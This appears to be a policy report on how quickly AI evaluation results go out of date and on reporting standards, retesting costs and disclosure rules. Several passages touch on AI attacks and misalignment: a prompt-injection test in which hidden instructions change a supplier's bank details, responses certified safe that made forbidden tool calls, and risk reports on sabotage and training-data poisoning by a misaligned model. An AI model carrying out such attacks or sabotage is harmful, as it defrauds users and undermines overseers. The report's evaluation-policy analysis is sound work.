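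If results go out of date in steps, a published score can stay accurate for months and then suddenly become wrong. Five weeks may still be a reasonable average, but it doesn't predict which week a jump will come. Small, frequent checks are better at catching jumps than large, rare ones. If interviews vary as much as Zara's did, one reviewer who scores about 110 recordings before a jump of 0.34 and another 110 after it would have about an 80% chance of detecting it.

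Zhang and Esposito offer three possible causes for the movement between updates. micro1 may have changed something outside the code it logged, the supplier may have changed the model without changing its name, or the interviews themselves may have changed. A fourth possibility is that the two reviewers became more lenient once they started working alongside each other, since the jump came just after B joined. The gap between their scores did not widen at that point, so a change in A's scoring alone can't explain the jump, but the method cannot detect a shift that both of them made. There is no direct evidence of such a shift, but micro1 could check for one by mixing some April recordings into a later batch without telling the reviewers.

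The applicants did change. Software and engineering roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% for those posted in August. The recordings don't include information about the job or the candidate, so Zhang and Esposito can't say how much of the change in scores came from Zara and how much from the people it interviewed. A customer has reason to distrust the old result in either case, but the cause matters to micro1 because engineers can fix the agent but not the mix of applicants. Noting the type of job beside each score would have made it possible to check at least part of this.

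The value of $q$ will differ for other agents. An agent should show less unexplained movement than Zara if its supplier serves a frozen model and the change log records all its settings, and more if it runs on an alias. Companies can use the same calculation, but they need numbers from their own repeated tests.

### Which results survive a change

Even when a new test is due, a company doesn't have to repeat everything. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that a claim needs rechecking after an update only if the update changes the tested system, conditions or assumptions the claim relies on. Its example uses made-up results for a law firm whose lawyers correct memos drafted by an AI application. Of 200 drafts about termination clauses, 38 contained a serious defect, and one still did after review. For memos about notice periods, the figures were 52 and 18. The firm could approve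 the tool for memos about termination clauses and reject it for memos about notice periods.

Applied to this firm, the principle gives quite different amounts of work for different changes:

| Change | What the firm has to test again | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions for the reviewing lawyers | Defects left after review | Defect rates in the drafts |
| A new type of request | Drafts and reviewed memos of that type | Results for the existing types |
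| A new model | Drafts and reviewed memos of every type | Sampling rules, reference answers and scoring rules |

The saving is considerable even in the last row. In the example, two lawyers independently list the authorities that each memo should cite, and their lists remain valid when the model changes, as long as the law stays the same.

How much testing the company repeats should also depend on the stakes and on what it knows about the change. If a supplier won't say what it altered, the law firm can't tell which results still hold. It would then have to rely on the tool for less, or stop using it if unexplained changes came too often.

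The effects of a change are hard to predict, as with Anthropic's limit on answer length. Zara's history gives mixed evidence on how well targeted retests would work. Engineers had worked on most of the checklist families that improved, while the families that no update addressed stayed flat, though several of those were already close to full marks. This suggests that a narrow retest would have found most of the improvement. But critical failures rose around the April update, and a retest limited to the planned improvements could have missed them. The late-May jump would not have prompted a retest at all. A company that saves money by using targeted retests therefore still needs a small sample that covers everything.

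Old results may no longer hold even if a rerun gives the same average. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average, some up and some down. After an update, only a task-by-task comparison would reveal such changes.

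### The cost of keeping a ranking current

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of partial retesting in more detail than most organisations have published. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and Kaggle, whose Game Arena has language models play one another at ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. By November 2026 the Arena's ranking had grown from 23 models to 39.

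The software that schedules the matches uses wins and losses to estimate each model's strength and, for each pair, the level of confidence about which model is stronger. Above 95% confidence, it reduces the number of further matches for that pair, down to none as confidence approaches 100%. At 98%, for example, it would stop after 78 of 100 planned matches. Most matches are therefore between models whose strengths are hard to tell apart.

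| Part of the November ranking | Matches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Results reused from 15 unchanged models | 28,573 | \$367,200, already spent |
| Extra matches between those 15 models | 2,081 | \$11,700 |
| Eight models run again in a new harness | 34,725 | About \$420,000 |
| Sixteen new models | 81,636 | \$639,100 |

The \$420,000 is what remains after subtracting the other three parts from the total. The whole ranking cost \$1.44 million, while playing every scheduled pair to its limit would have cost \$3.81 million. The software mistakenly counted each match in two team games four times, so it stopped those games too early. Plomecka and colleagues calculate that the saving would be at least 61% even without this mistake.

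The harness change affected only eight of the original 23 models, but each match involves two models, and 55% of the old matches included at least one of those eight and could no longer be used. In the reruns, all eight models gained between 21 and 101 rating points. A gain of 101 points turns an even match into one where the model can expect about 64% of the match points. Some models moved by as many as eight places relative to the rest of the original group. Reusing the old matches would have ranked these models too low.

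The \$11,700 for unchanged models didn't pay for a check on drift, so it isn't as cheap a refresh as it looks. Plomecka and colleagues assume that a pinned model version stays the same, and their software schedules more matches only when the order of a pair is still uncertain. It wouldn't normally replay a settled pair to see whether one of the models had changed. Only 2 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models swapped places between the two rankings, partly because both rankings used the same 28,573 matches.

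A rating can also go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. GPT-5.5's rating fell from 311 points to 284 with no change to the model or its harness, because the rating depends on the models it plays against. A success rate on a fixed set of tasks doesn't depend on other models.

Poker made up a fifth of the matches but nearly three-quarters of the spending. The poker data stop on 8 October, while data for the other nine games run to 11 November, and 11 of the 39 models have no poker results. Plomecka and colleagues don't explain why the poker data end earlier. An organisation with one very expensive test may reasonably refresh it less often, but it should date each test separately, because a single date on the ranking makes the oldest part look newer than it is.

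To see how much accuracy the shortcuts lose, Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on a complete chess tournament between 18 models. With 24% of the matches, it put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament. It did much worse on first place, ranking the runner-up first in 77.5% of the trials. But the top two models were only 6.7 points apart in the full tournament, well within the margin of error, so a customer could not have relied on the complete results to choose between them either.

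## Proposed reporting standards and how far published reports meet them

Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon trying to find out why two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified were ten points apart (*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, 2026). One tester had used the official harness and the other a custom one. Even the official setup was hard to reconstruct, because the maintainers had since changed what the harness's version label pointed to. Since August 2025, researchers and government institutes have proposed several standards for what details to report with a score.

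### What the proposals ask for

The most detailed proposed standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Most criteria have a minimum and a stricter level for full credit. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. All the information has to be in one document, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere. STREAM covers only sets of test questions or tasks, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity.

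Developers must also state what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they committed to this before testing. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer states in advance that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. Without such a commitment, a developer whose model scores 65% could set the threshold at 70% afterwards and still rule out that skill.

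Two other proposals have similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for each model, listing its languages, its results on each benchmark, the scoring and prompting methods, and any outside assessments. Such a card can expose gaps in reporting. The example for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model, lists 11 capability scores, six of them with no scoring method, and has no safety results or outside assessments.

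Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) instead built a public tool, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that collects results from existing databases, flags missing information, and traces each score to the exact test used. For example, the score of 0.994 reported for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH comes from a smaller set of problems called MATH-500.

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) propose that testers publish the full record of each attempt at a task, called a rollout. A rollout card combines these records with the scoring rules and a list of what each score left out. Other people can then rescore the same attempts or ask new questions about them. When Masters and colleagues examined the public records of an earlier study of tool safety, they found that 20.6% of the responses it had certified as safe included forbidden tool calls.

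Governments have written more general guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The network's *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators on tests with automatic scoring. It leaves agent tests out of scope but notes that much of the advice applies to them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian government's website in a series by the network's members, says that for any kind of evaluation, evaluators should disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the system and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest.

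These proposals agree that a report should state the system tested, the tasks, and the scoring method. They differ more on the rest. STREAM calls for a comparison with human experts or a reason for not having one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template for recording agent runs includes the cost and the number of failures of each kind, and OpenAI's playbook also covers cost. Only the Canadian post includes conflicts of interest in its minimum, and only Dhar and colleagues require a procedure for outsiders to challenge a result.

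Hardly any of the proposals deal with how long a result lasts:

| Proposal | Model version | Date of the test | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Yes, and whether customers get the same version | No | No, but requires a forecast for the next 3–6 months |
| EvalCards | Yes, for outside assessments | No | A confirmed complaint should lead to a correction or more testing |
| Rollout Cards | Run details, plus versions of the scoring rules where available | Timing of steps within a run | No |
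| Evaluation Cards | Matches different names for the same model | Not among the main reproducibility fields | No, but has an optional label for outdated models and benchmarks |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template | The name used to request the model | Yes | No |
| Canadian post | Yes | No, but covers when the test questions were written | No |
| Network guidance | Yes, with the provider and the version of the test code | As a timestamp in the run logs | No |

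The date matters most when a tester used a model alias, because a reader can at least check it against the provider's change log. The provider's name is also useful because, as the network warns, companies may serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, which can make it perform worse.

STREAM requires developers to forecast how much better harnesses and prompting might improve the model's performance in the next few months, and what this would mean for the risk. The forecast works almost like an expiry date. If a developer expects a large improvement by spring, a regulator knows not to rely on the autumn score for long. But the forecast covers only improvements in capability, so a customer wouldn't learn from it that an update might make the agent worse.

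An optional label in Evaluation Cards marks a benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded. It could have helped after OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, but only if someone had filled it in.

### How far published reports meet the standards

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the spring 2025 launch reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, but only eight were fully met. Reporting on any single test was much less complete. The best-documented tests in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and no test in the Gemini report met more than five of 19.

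None of the reports included an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a description of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Because these reports were among the most detailed available, other developers' reports were probably worse. All three auditors had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before publishing them. The launch reports came out before STREAM, so the audit shows what developers did without a standard to follow.

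A missing caveat about a test's format can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, where the models had to pick one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the launch report might have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have noted the difference at the time, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement.

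The audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi covers papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields and averaged the scores:

| What the paper should disclose | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
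| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the model. None pinned its test environment, which requires a digest (a code calculated from the environment's exact contents). Several gave only a label, but a maintainer can reassign the same label to a different environment.

Agent papers have a lower average than the other papers because they score lower on cost, benchmark details and failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which applies only to agents, lowers the agent papers' average, but by their own figures, removing that field would reduce the average from 0.38 to 0.36.

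A single auditor did all the scoring, and some of the decisions look inconsistent. The SWE-bench paper states that the models always chose the likeliest next token and had one attempt per task, but it received half marks for model settings, partly because it didn't name the software that ran the open-weight model. The AgentBench paper received full marks despite the same omission. Giving the SWE-bench paper full marks would raise the agent average by only about 0.01. A second auditor might change other scores, and twelve papers are too few to represent the field.

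The largest audit comes from the Evaluation Cards tool, which covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the limit on output length. When a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the developers supplied none of these details and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them.

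Some of these blanks may exist only in the databases, because a developer could have published a setting in a PDF that nobody copied into the structured record. But the blanks still make comparison harder, since a reader comparing hundreds of models will probably use the database.

The tool also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation. Obscure and popular models count equally in this figure, so the share may be lower for the models people use most. Where several organisations reported results on the same measure, the results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Because so many settings are missing, readers often can't tell whether a difference comes from the setup or a mistake.

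Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and none showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. They counted one repository as two entries because its parts behaved differently. Of the 51 entries, 31 dropped such runs without a visible count, 11 included them in the score and nine recorded them elsewhere.

How crashes are counted can change a result. If an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 63 and crashes on 10, its score is 63% when crashes count as failures and 70% when the software drops them. Other scoring rules can have a larger effect. Masters and colleagues rescored saved outputs from several benchmarks and found differences of up to 20.9 percentage points. On one test of machine-learning work, the pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3% under a different definition of a pass.

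None of these audits measures how well companies report on agent products like the thirty in the AI Agent Index, most of which had no published safety results.

### A sample record

An entry that a customer could use doesn't have to be long. This one is for Brindle, an invented agent that enters supplier invoices into a firm's accounts:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Brindle enters ordinary supplier invoices correctly without help |
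| Agent tested | Brindle 4.2 with default settings, as sold; a fixed model version; access to email and accounting software; a person approves payments |
| Test dates | 3–5 November 2026 |
| Tasks | 200 invoices in English, chosen at random from five customers' 2026 records and kept private |
| Scoring | A program compares each entry with an accountant's; a person checked 40 |
| Budget and cost | Three attempts per invoice, 40 steps each; average cost \$0.21 per attempt |
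| Result | First attempt correct for 164 invoices (82%, 95% interval 76% to 87%); all three correct for 138 (69%) |
| Failed first attempts | 21 wrong amounts, 8 wrong suppliers, 4 reached the step limit, 3 crashed |
| Attack test | Hidden instructions changed a supplier's bank details in 7 of 80 scenarios, within ten tries each; all safeguards on; attackers had practised on version 4.2 |
| Testers | Our staff ran the invoice test; an outside firm that we paid ran the attack test |
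| Withheld | The text of successful attacks. A national AI institute saw it on 20 November, and its signed statement is attached |
| Previous result | Version 4.1 scored 79% on the same invoices in August |
| Next test | After any change to the model, tools, safeguards or approval rules, and by 3 February 2027 at the latest |
| Corrections | An address for complaints, with a reply within 30 days |

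The company would probably put the 82% on its product page, but a customer who processes similar invoices every day would care more about the 69%. The record also shows that the three-point gain since August may be due to chance. If the two versions' results on the same invoices have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the gain. A firm with German suppliers can see from the record that the test doesn't cover its work.

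Most of the rows come from one or more of the proposals, but the row for the next test does not, because none of the proposals requires developers to set a date for that test or name the changes that would make new results necessary.

### Withholding details that could help attackers

The most serious objection to detailed reporting is that it could help people misuse a model. A report on a biological test might reveal which step of making a weapon the model explains best. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body of AI developers, responds by sorting information about such tests into three groups:

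- The public can see the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limitations, usually with the names of the models and an example question.
- Trusted experts and government agencies can also see the full threat scenario, the detailed method and the main steps testers took to improve the model's performance.
- Only those who need to act on it, such as the developer or a security agency, can see specific weaknesses and private test data.

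The brief allows wider sharing of a weakness after the developer fixes it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

McCaslin and colleagues use a similar division but add a way to check what the public can't see. The developer leaves the dangerous details out of its report, shows them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the report. Their standard, STREAM, treats the withheld item as disclosed if the developer does this. Without this check, a developer could leave out an embarrassing detail and say that it was dangerous.

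The two proposals disagree about how much to publish about elicitation. STREAM calls for publishing the tools, prompts and computing limits unless they are sensitive, while the Frontier Model Forum would usually share these only with trusted experts. The Forum's brief notes that its experts were divided and that many favoured publication. STREAM's rule seems better for most tests, because a reader who doesn't know how hard the testers tried can't judge a low score. A prompt that reliably gets weapons advice out of a model is a clear exception to publication.

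An outside statement may confirm only that an institute received the details of a test, not that the test was well designed. STREAM's criteria cover only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test could meet all of them if it were well documented. A useful statement would specify what the outside body saw, which version the statement covers, and whether the body agreed with the developer's conclusion. It should also disclose whether the developer had to approve it, as OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

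Developers can often publish an example question without the dangerous parts. STREAM's invented example asks how to modify a virus, with the virus, genes and laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see that the answer needs several detailed procedures and that the question was harder than 54% of those in the test. That tells them much more than a title like "bioweapons knowledge questions", which is nearly all that Anthropic's Claude 4 report gave about one private set of 33 questions.

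### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because they may end up in a later model's training data. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example gives readers much of the benefit and keeps the rest of the test private. The Canadian post recommends withholding a large part of each test and having impartial outsiders keep it. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

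Rollout cards make this problem harder because a full record of an attempt includes the task. Masters and colleagues let testers remove parts of a record or restrict access to it, as long as they note on the card what is missing and why. For a private test, a sensible compromise would be to publish the scoring rules and failure counts and give the full records only to approved researchers.

Developers can tune a model to a test without seeing its questions. If they get a score on every question for each version of the model, they can keep whatever changes raise the total. SecureBio therefore gives developers only overall statistics on its private tests and forbids training on any part of its evaluations. It also adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked material easier to find.

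This protection makes it harder to correct a score after an audit, because the correction requires the result for each task. The outside tester can solve this by keeping the individual results and recalculating the score when someone finds a broken question.

Testers can also fit their prompts and settings too closely to a test. The network advises them to set aside a handful of tasks for exploration, about 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This keeps tasks that shaped the setup out of the final score, but it leaves fewer tasks for the final measurement. With 100 tasks, about 25 would remain, and a score near 70% would have a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way, compared with 9 points for all 100. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and small tests may need a different split or tuning tasks from another source.

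Most of these proposals standardise how developers describe a test but leave the choice of test open. This avoids a fixed list of approved tests, which would give developers an obvious target. The Canadian post warns that rigid standards can encourage gaming. However, a developer can still choose a flattering test and describe it fully, so readers have to check whether the tasks resemble the work they have in mind.

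### The burden on small developers

McCaslin and colleagues say that a few sentences are enough for many of the 28 criteria, and they provide a three-page template. This makes reporting on every test more manageable for a company with, say, ten employees. A developer can describe its threat scenarios and standard settings once for all its tests. If its model is well behind the leading ones, it can compare the model with a stronger one instead of paying experts to take the test, as long as it explains why it has no human comparison.

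Software can do much of the rest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines each that make two open-source harnesses save a record at the end of every run. After that, each new record takes almost no extra work. The records also help the developer, who may otherwise spend days working out which settings produced last month's score. Reuel and colleagues accept partly completed cards because earlier standards that relied on people filling in long forms had little success.

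These replies are convincing about the cost of writing a report, but repeated attempts, adaptive attacks and human comparisons can still be expensive to run. The network doesn't say which of its recommendations a small evaluator should put first. The Canadian post's principle that disclosure should depend on the risk seems reasonable. A company whose agent sorts photographs could publish one run on 50 tasks, as long as it states that this is all it did and gives the wide margin of error. A company of the same size whose agent can move customers' money should also have to pay for an attack test, because being small doesn't reduce what its customers could lose.

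## When company policies and laws require a new report

None of the reporting standards sets a date for the next test, but several company policies and laws require developers to report again. Anthropic promises a new report every three to six months. California requires a new report whenever a developer releases or substantially modifies a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable of its time). Most of these rules deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons, and apply to the companies that train the models. They rarely cover a firm that builds an agent on someone else's model.

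### Who has to report, and to whom

The three main company policies are voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, requires Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all of the company's public models and some internal ones as of a single date. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biological risk under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework's second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3 in September 2025.

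California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with over \$500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, whoever made the model. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

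| Rule | Who reports | What starts the duty | What the public sees | What only others see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic | 3–6 months since the last report; release of a significantly more capable model; finding that an internal model poses significantly more risk (within 30 days) | Risk Report, with each redaction disclosed | Full text, for at least 200 staff and any formal outside reviewer |
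| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | OpenAI | A new frontier model; a significant change in deployment that makes the old reports inapplicable | Findings at launch | Full reports, for an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | Google | First release of a frontier model; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or much better performance | No report on a fixed schedule | Serious unresolved risks, which Google aims to share with governments |
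| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Release; a change or event that undermines the last report's conclusion; six months, for the most capable models; a serious incident | A summary, where it helps to assess or reduce the risk | Full Model Report and incident reports, for the EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Release; substantial modification; a serious incident (usually within 15 days) | For many uses, an entry in a public database | Technical documents and incident reports, for national authorities |
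| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Release of a new or substantially modified model; three months, for risks from internal use; a critical safety incident (within 15 days) | Launch report and safety framework | Summaries of internal risks and incident reports, for the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Largely as in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Launch report and safety framework | Incident reports, for a state office |

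Nearly every trigger in the table depends on a word like "significant", "material" or "substantial", and the developer first decides whether it applies. SB 53 doesn't define a substantial modification. A developer could also make many small updates, none of which counts as substantial, and end up with a very different product. Anthropic's October 2024 policy addressed this by calling for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for gains in efficiency) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. A developer could apply the same idea to an agent by counting changes to the agent's tools and prompts.

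Regulators can get newer information than the public. In California, large developers send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. A customer might see nothing new until the next launch. This delay is defensible for risks that come only from use inside the company, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide how far to trust a product.

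The EU Code's six-month rule leaves a gap for safeguards, because a developer doesn't have to send the regular update if the model hasn't changed since the last one. An attack success rate can rise while the model stays the same, as it did when Google's researchers used a stronger attacking model. The Code does require an update if outside developments undermine the earlier conclusion, but a developer that has stopped testing may not find out about them.

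Whether a promise is legally enforceable also depends on which document it appears in. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. Anthropic's scaling policy leaves legal requirements to separate compliance documents, so a late Risk Report might break a public promise without breaking the law. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its scaling policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. The state requirements may not last, because a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

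### Anthropic's Risk Reports in practice

Anthropic piloted this kind of report in 2025 before making it a regular duty. It mostly used evidence up to 20 August, sent a draft to METR and an internal review team, and finished the report on 26 October. The reviewers could read the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers therefore got a report that outsiders had already checked, but most of its evidence was at least nine weeks old.

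In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month it rewrote its scaling policy and issued the first Risk Report under the new version. The second followed on 14 August, just inside the six-month limit. METR reviewed parts of this work each time, but only after publication:

| Report | Published | Part that METR reviewed | Review published |
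|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | The report, in two versions | 12 March |
| First Risk Report | Late February | Risks from automated AI research | 8 May |
| Second Risk Report | 14 August | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | 20 October |
| Second Risk Report | 14 August | Risks from automated AI research | 5 November |

The reviews of the two Risk Reports took roughly ten to twelve weeks to appear. By the time METR published its review of the first, Anthropic had issued a system card for a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cautions in a footnote that the February conclusion does not apply to that model, because the report's claims cover only Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

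The review also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the number of people surveyed, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report in response. Anyone who downloaded the report in February would therefore need to check for a later version.

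Anthropic covered Mythos Preview before August in a separate risk report. That report includes a useful list of observations that could change the assessment, so readers know what would make it out of date. The policy doesn't require such a list, although it does call for a description of how Anthropic will keep monitoring each risk.

### What was new in the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, with a short section on other models. In his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes almost all of the report's 186 pages as meaningfully new. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The report reuses a list from earlier reports of eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, such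 as poisoning the training data of later models.

A rule that required reports only at launch would not have covered Model 2, because Anthropic had no plan to release it. The company still used the model heavily for coding and other internal work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model can be dangerous before any customer has used it, because risks like sabotage of safety research can arise inside the company.

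But the report left out Claude Opus 5, which was already available to the public when the report came out. The report covered the situation as of 15 July, and Anthropic released Opus 5 later that month. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect a week before the coverage date, allows up to 30 days between that date and publication. Anthropic's reason was that constant last-minute changes make it hard to write a thorough report. That is reasonable, but if the next report comes six months after this one, readers will by then be relying on information that is seven months old.

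Between the two Risk Reports, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons once. It described the first revision as mostly a clarification. In the latest version, Anthropic crosses the research threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate and automated research is a plausible major cause. Steady progress doesn't count, even if it would slow without AI tools. A reader who compares "not crossed" in February with "not crossed" in August has to check what the threshold was each time. Mowshowitz considers the new research wording acceptable but worries that companies will loosen a threshold when a model is about to cross it.

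Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In June, the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 had mistakenly given the alignment risk as "low", while the body of the card gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June and recorded the correction in a dated list at the front. A reader who had kept the original could have seen "low" in both June and August and concluded that nothing had changed.

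The August report also revealed that Anthropic had handled 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had activated the set of protections that includes these filters in May 2025. If the eleven months were continuous, they must have included February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report. The policy would not have required an extra report for this lapse, because both off-cycle triggers depend on a new or newly assessed model. However, scheduled reports must discuss noteworthy changes and lapses in safeguards since the last report.

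### How independent the reviews were

METR had very different access for its two reviews of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight, and they had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

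The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing text. This is much better for readers, who otherwise can't tell whether the company has cut parts of a review.

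Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report both covers a model that has crossed the main threshold for automated AI research and has redactions that would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. The company's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board) decides whether the redactions are that serious. The trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR's work therefore seems to have gone beyond what the policy required.

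When a full review is required, Anthropic has to send the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to the board, and it asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they have to assess whether the redactions are justified. If Anthropic had followed this timetable in August, readers would have had an outside opinion by late September. About once a year, Anthropic also pays a third party to check whether it followed the policy's procedures. This check should catch late reports, but it shouldn't be expected to catch poor ones.

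*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports for making Anthropic more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. For example, in the disagreement over the early warning threshold, an outside reader would have found it hard to challenge Anthropic's judgement without the data that METR saw.

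### Reporting after a change

The best argument for reporting after a change is that an old result is most likely to be wrong then. Under the EU Code, if a deliberate change would undermine the last report's conclusion, the developer must finish a new assessment before putting the changed model on the market, so customers never use a version that nobody has assessed. Developers also save money by not retesting products that haven't changed.

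A change in who can use a model may also require a new report. OpenAI published a system card for a preview of GPT-5.6 and planned an updated one for general release. Having more users leads to more attempts at misuse, even if the model is identical.

This approach fails when the developer doesn't notice a change, as with Anthropic's routing error in 2025, or doesn't think it matters. People can disagree even about changes everyone can see, as METR's review shows. A developer that wants to avoid a new report also has a reason to describe an update as minor.

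### Reporting on a calendar

When a report is due on a fixed date, the company has to publish it whether or not anyone admits that something important has changed. Customers and reporters know when to expect it and can ask why if it is late. The company also has to look back over events that seemed minor at the time, such as a filter that was off for one group of users.

Anthropic's history shows the risk of setting testing deadlines too close together. Its first scaling policy, from 2023, required tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in steps. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Anthropic benefited from the looser rule,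 but its explanation is believable, since running a weak test more often doesn't improve it.

An interval can also be too long. Seven months is far longer than the five weeks or so for which Zara's quality score stayed informative. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because a conclusion that a model is well short of a dangerous threshold can remain valid through more drift than an exact score can. For the same reason, a developer that wanted to publish an attack success rate could not justify a six-month interval by pointing to Anthropic's Risk Reports.

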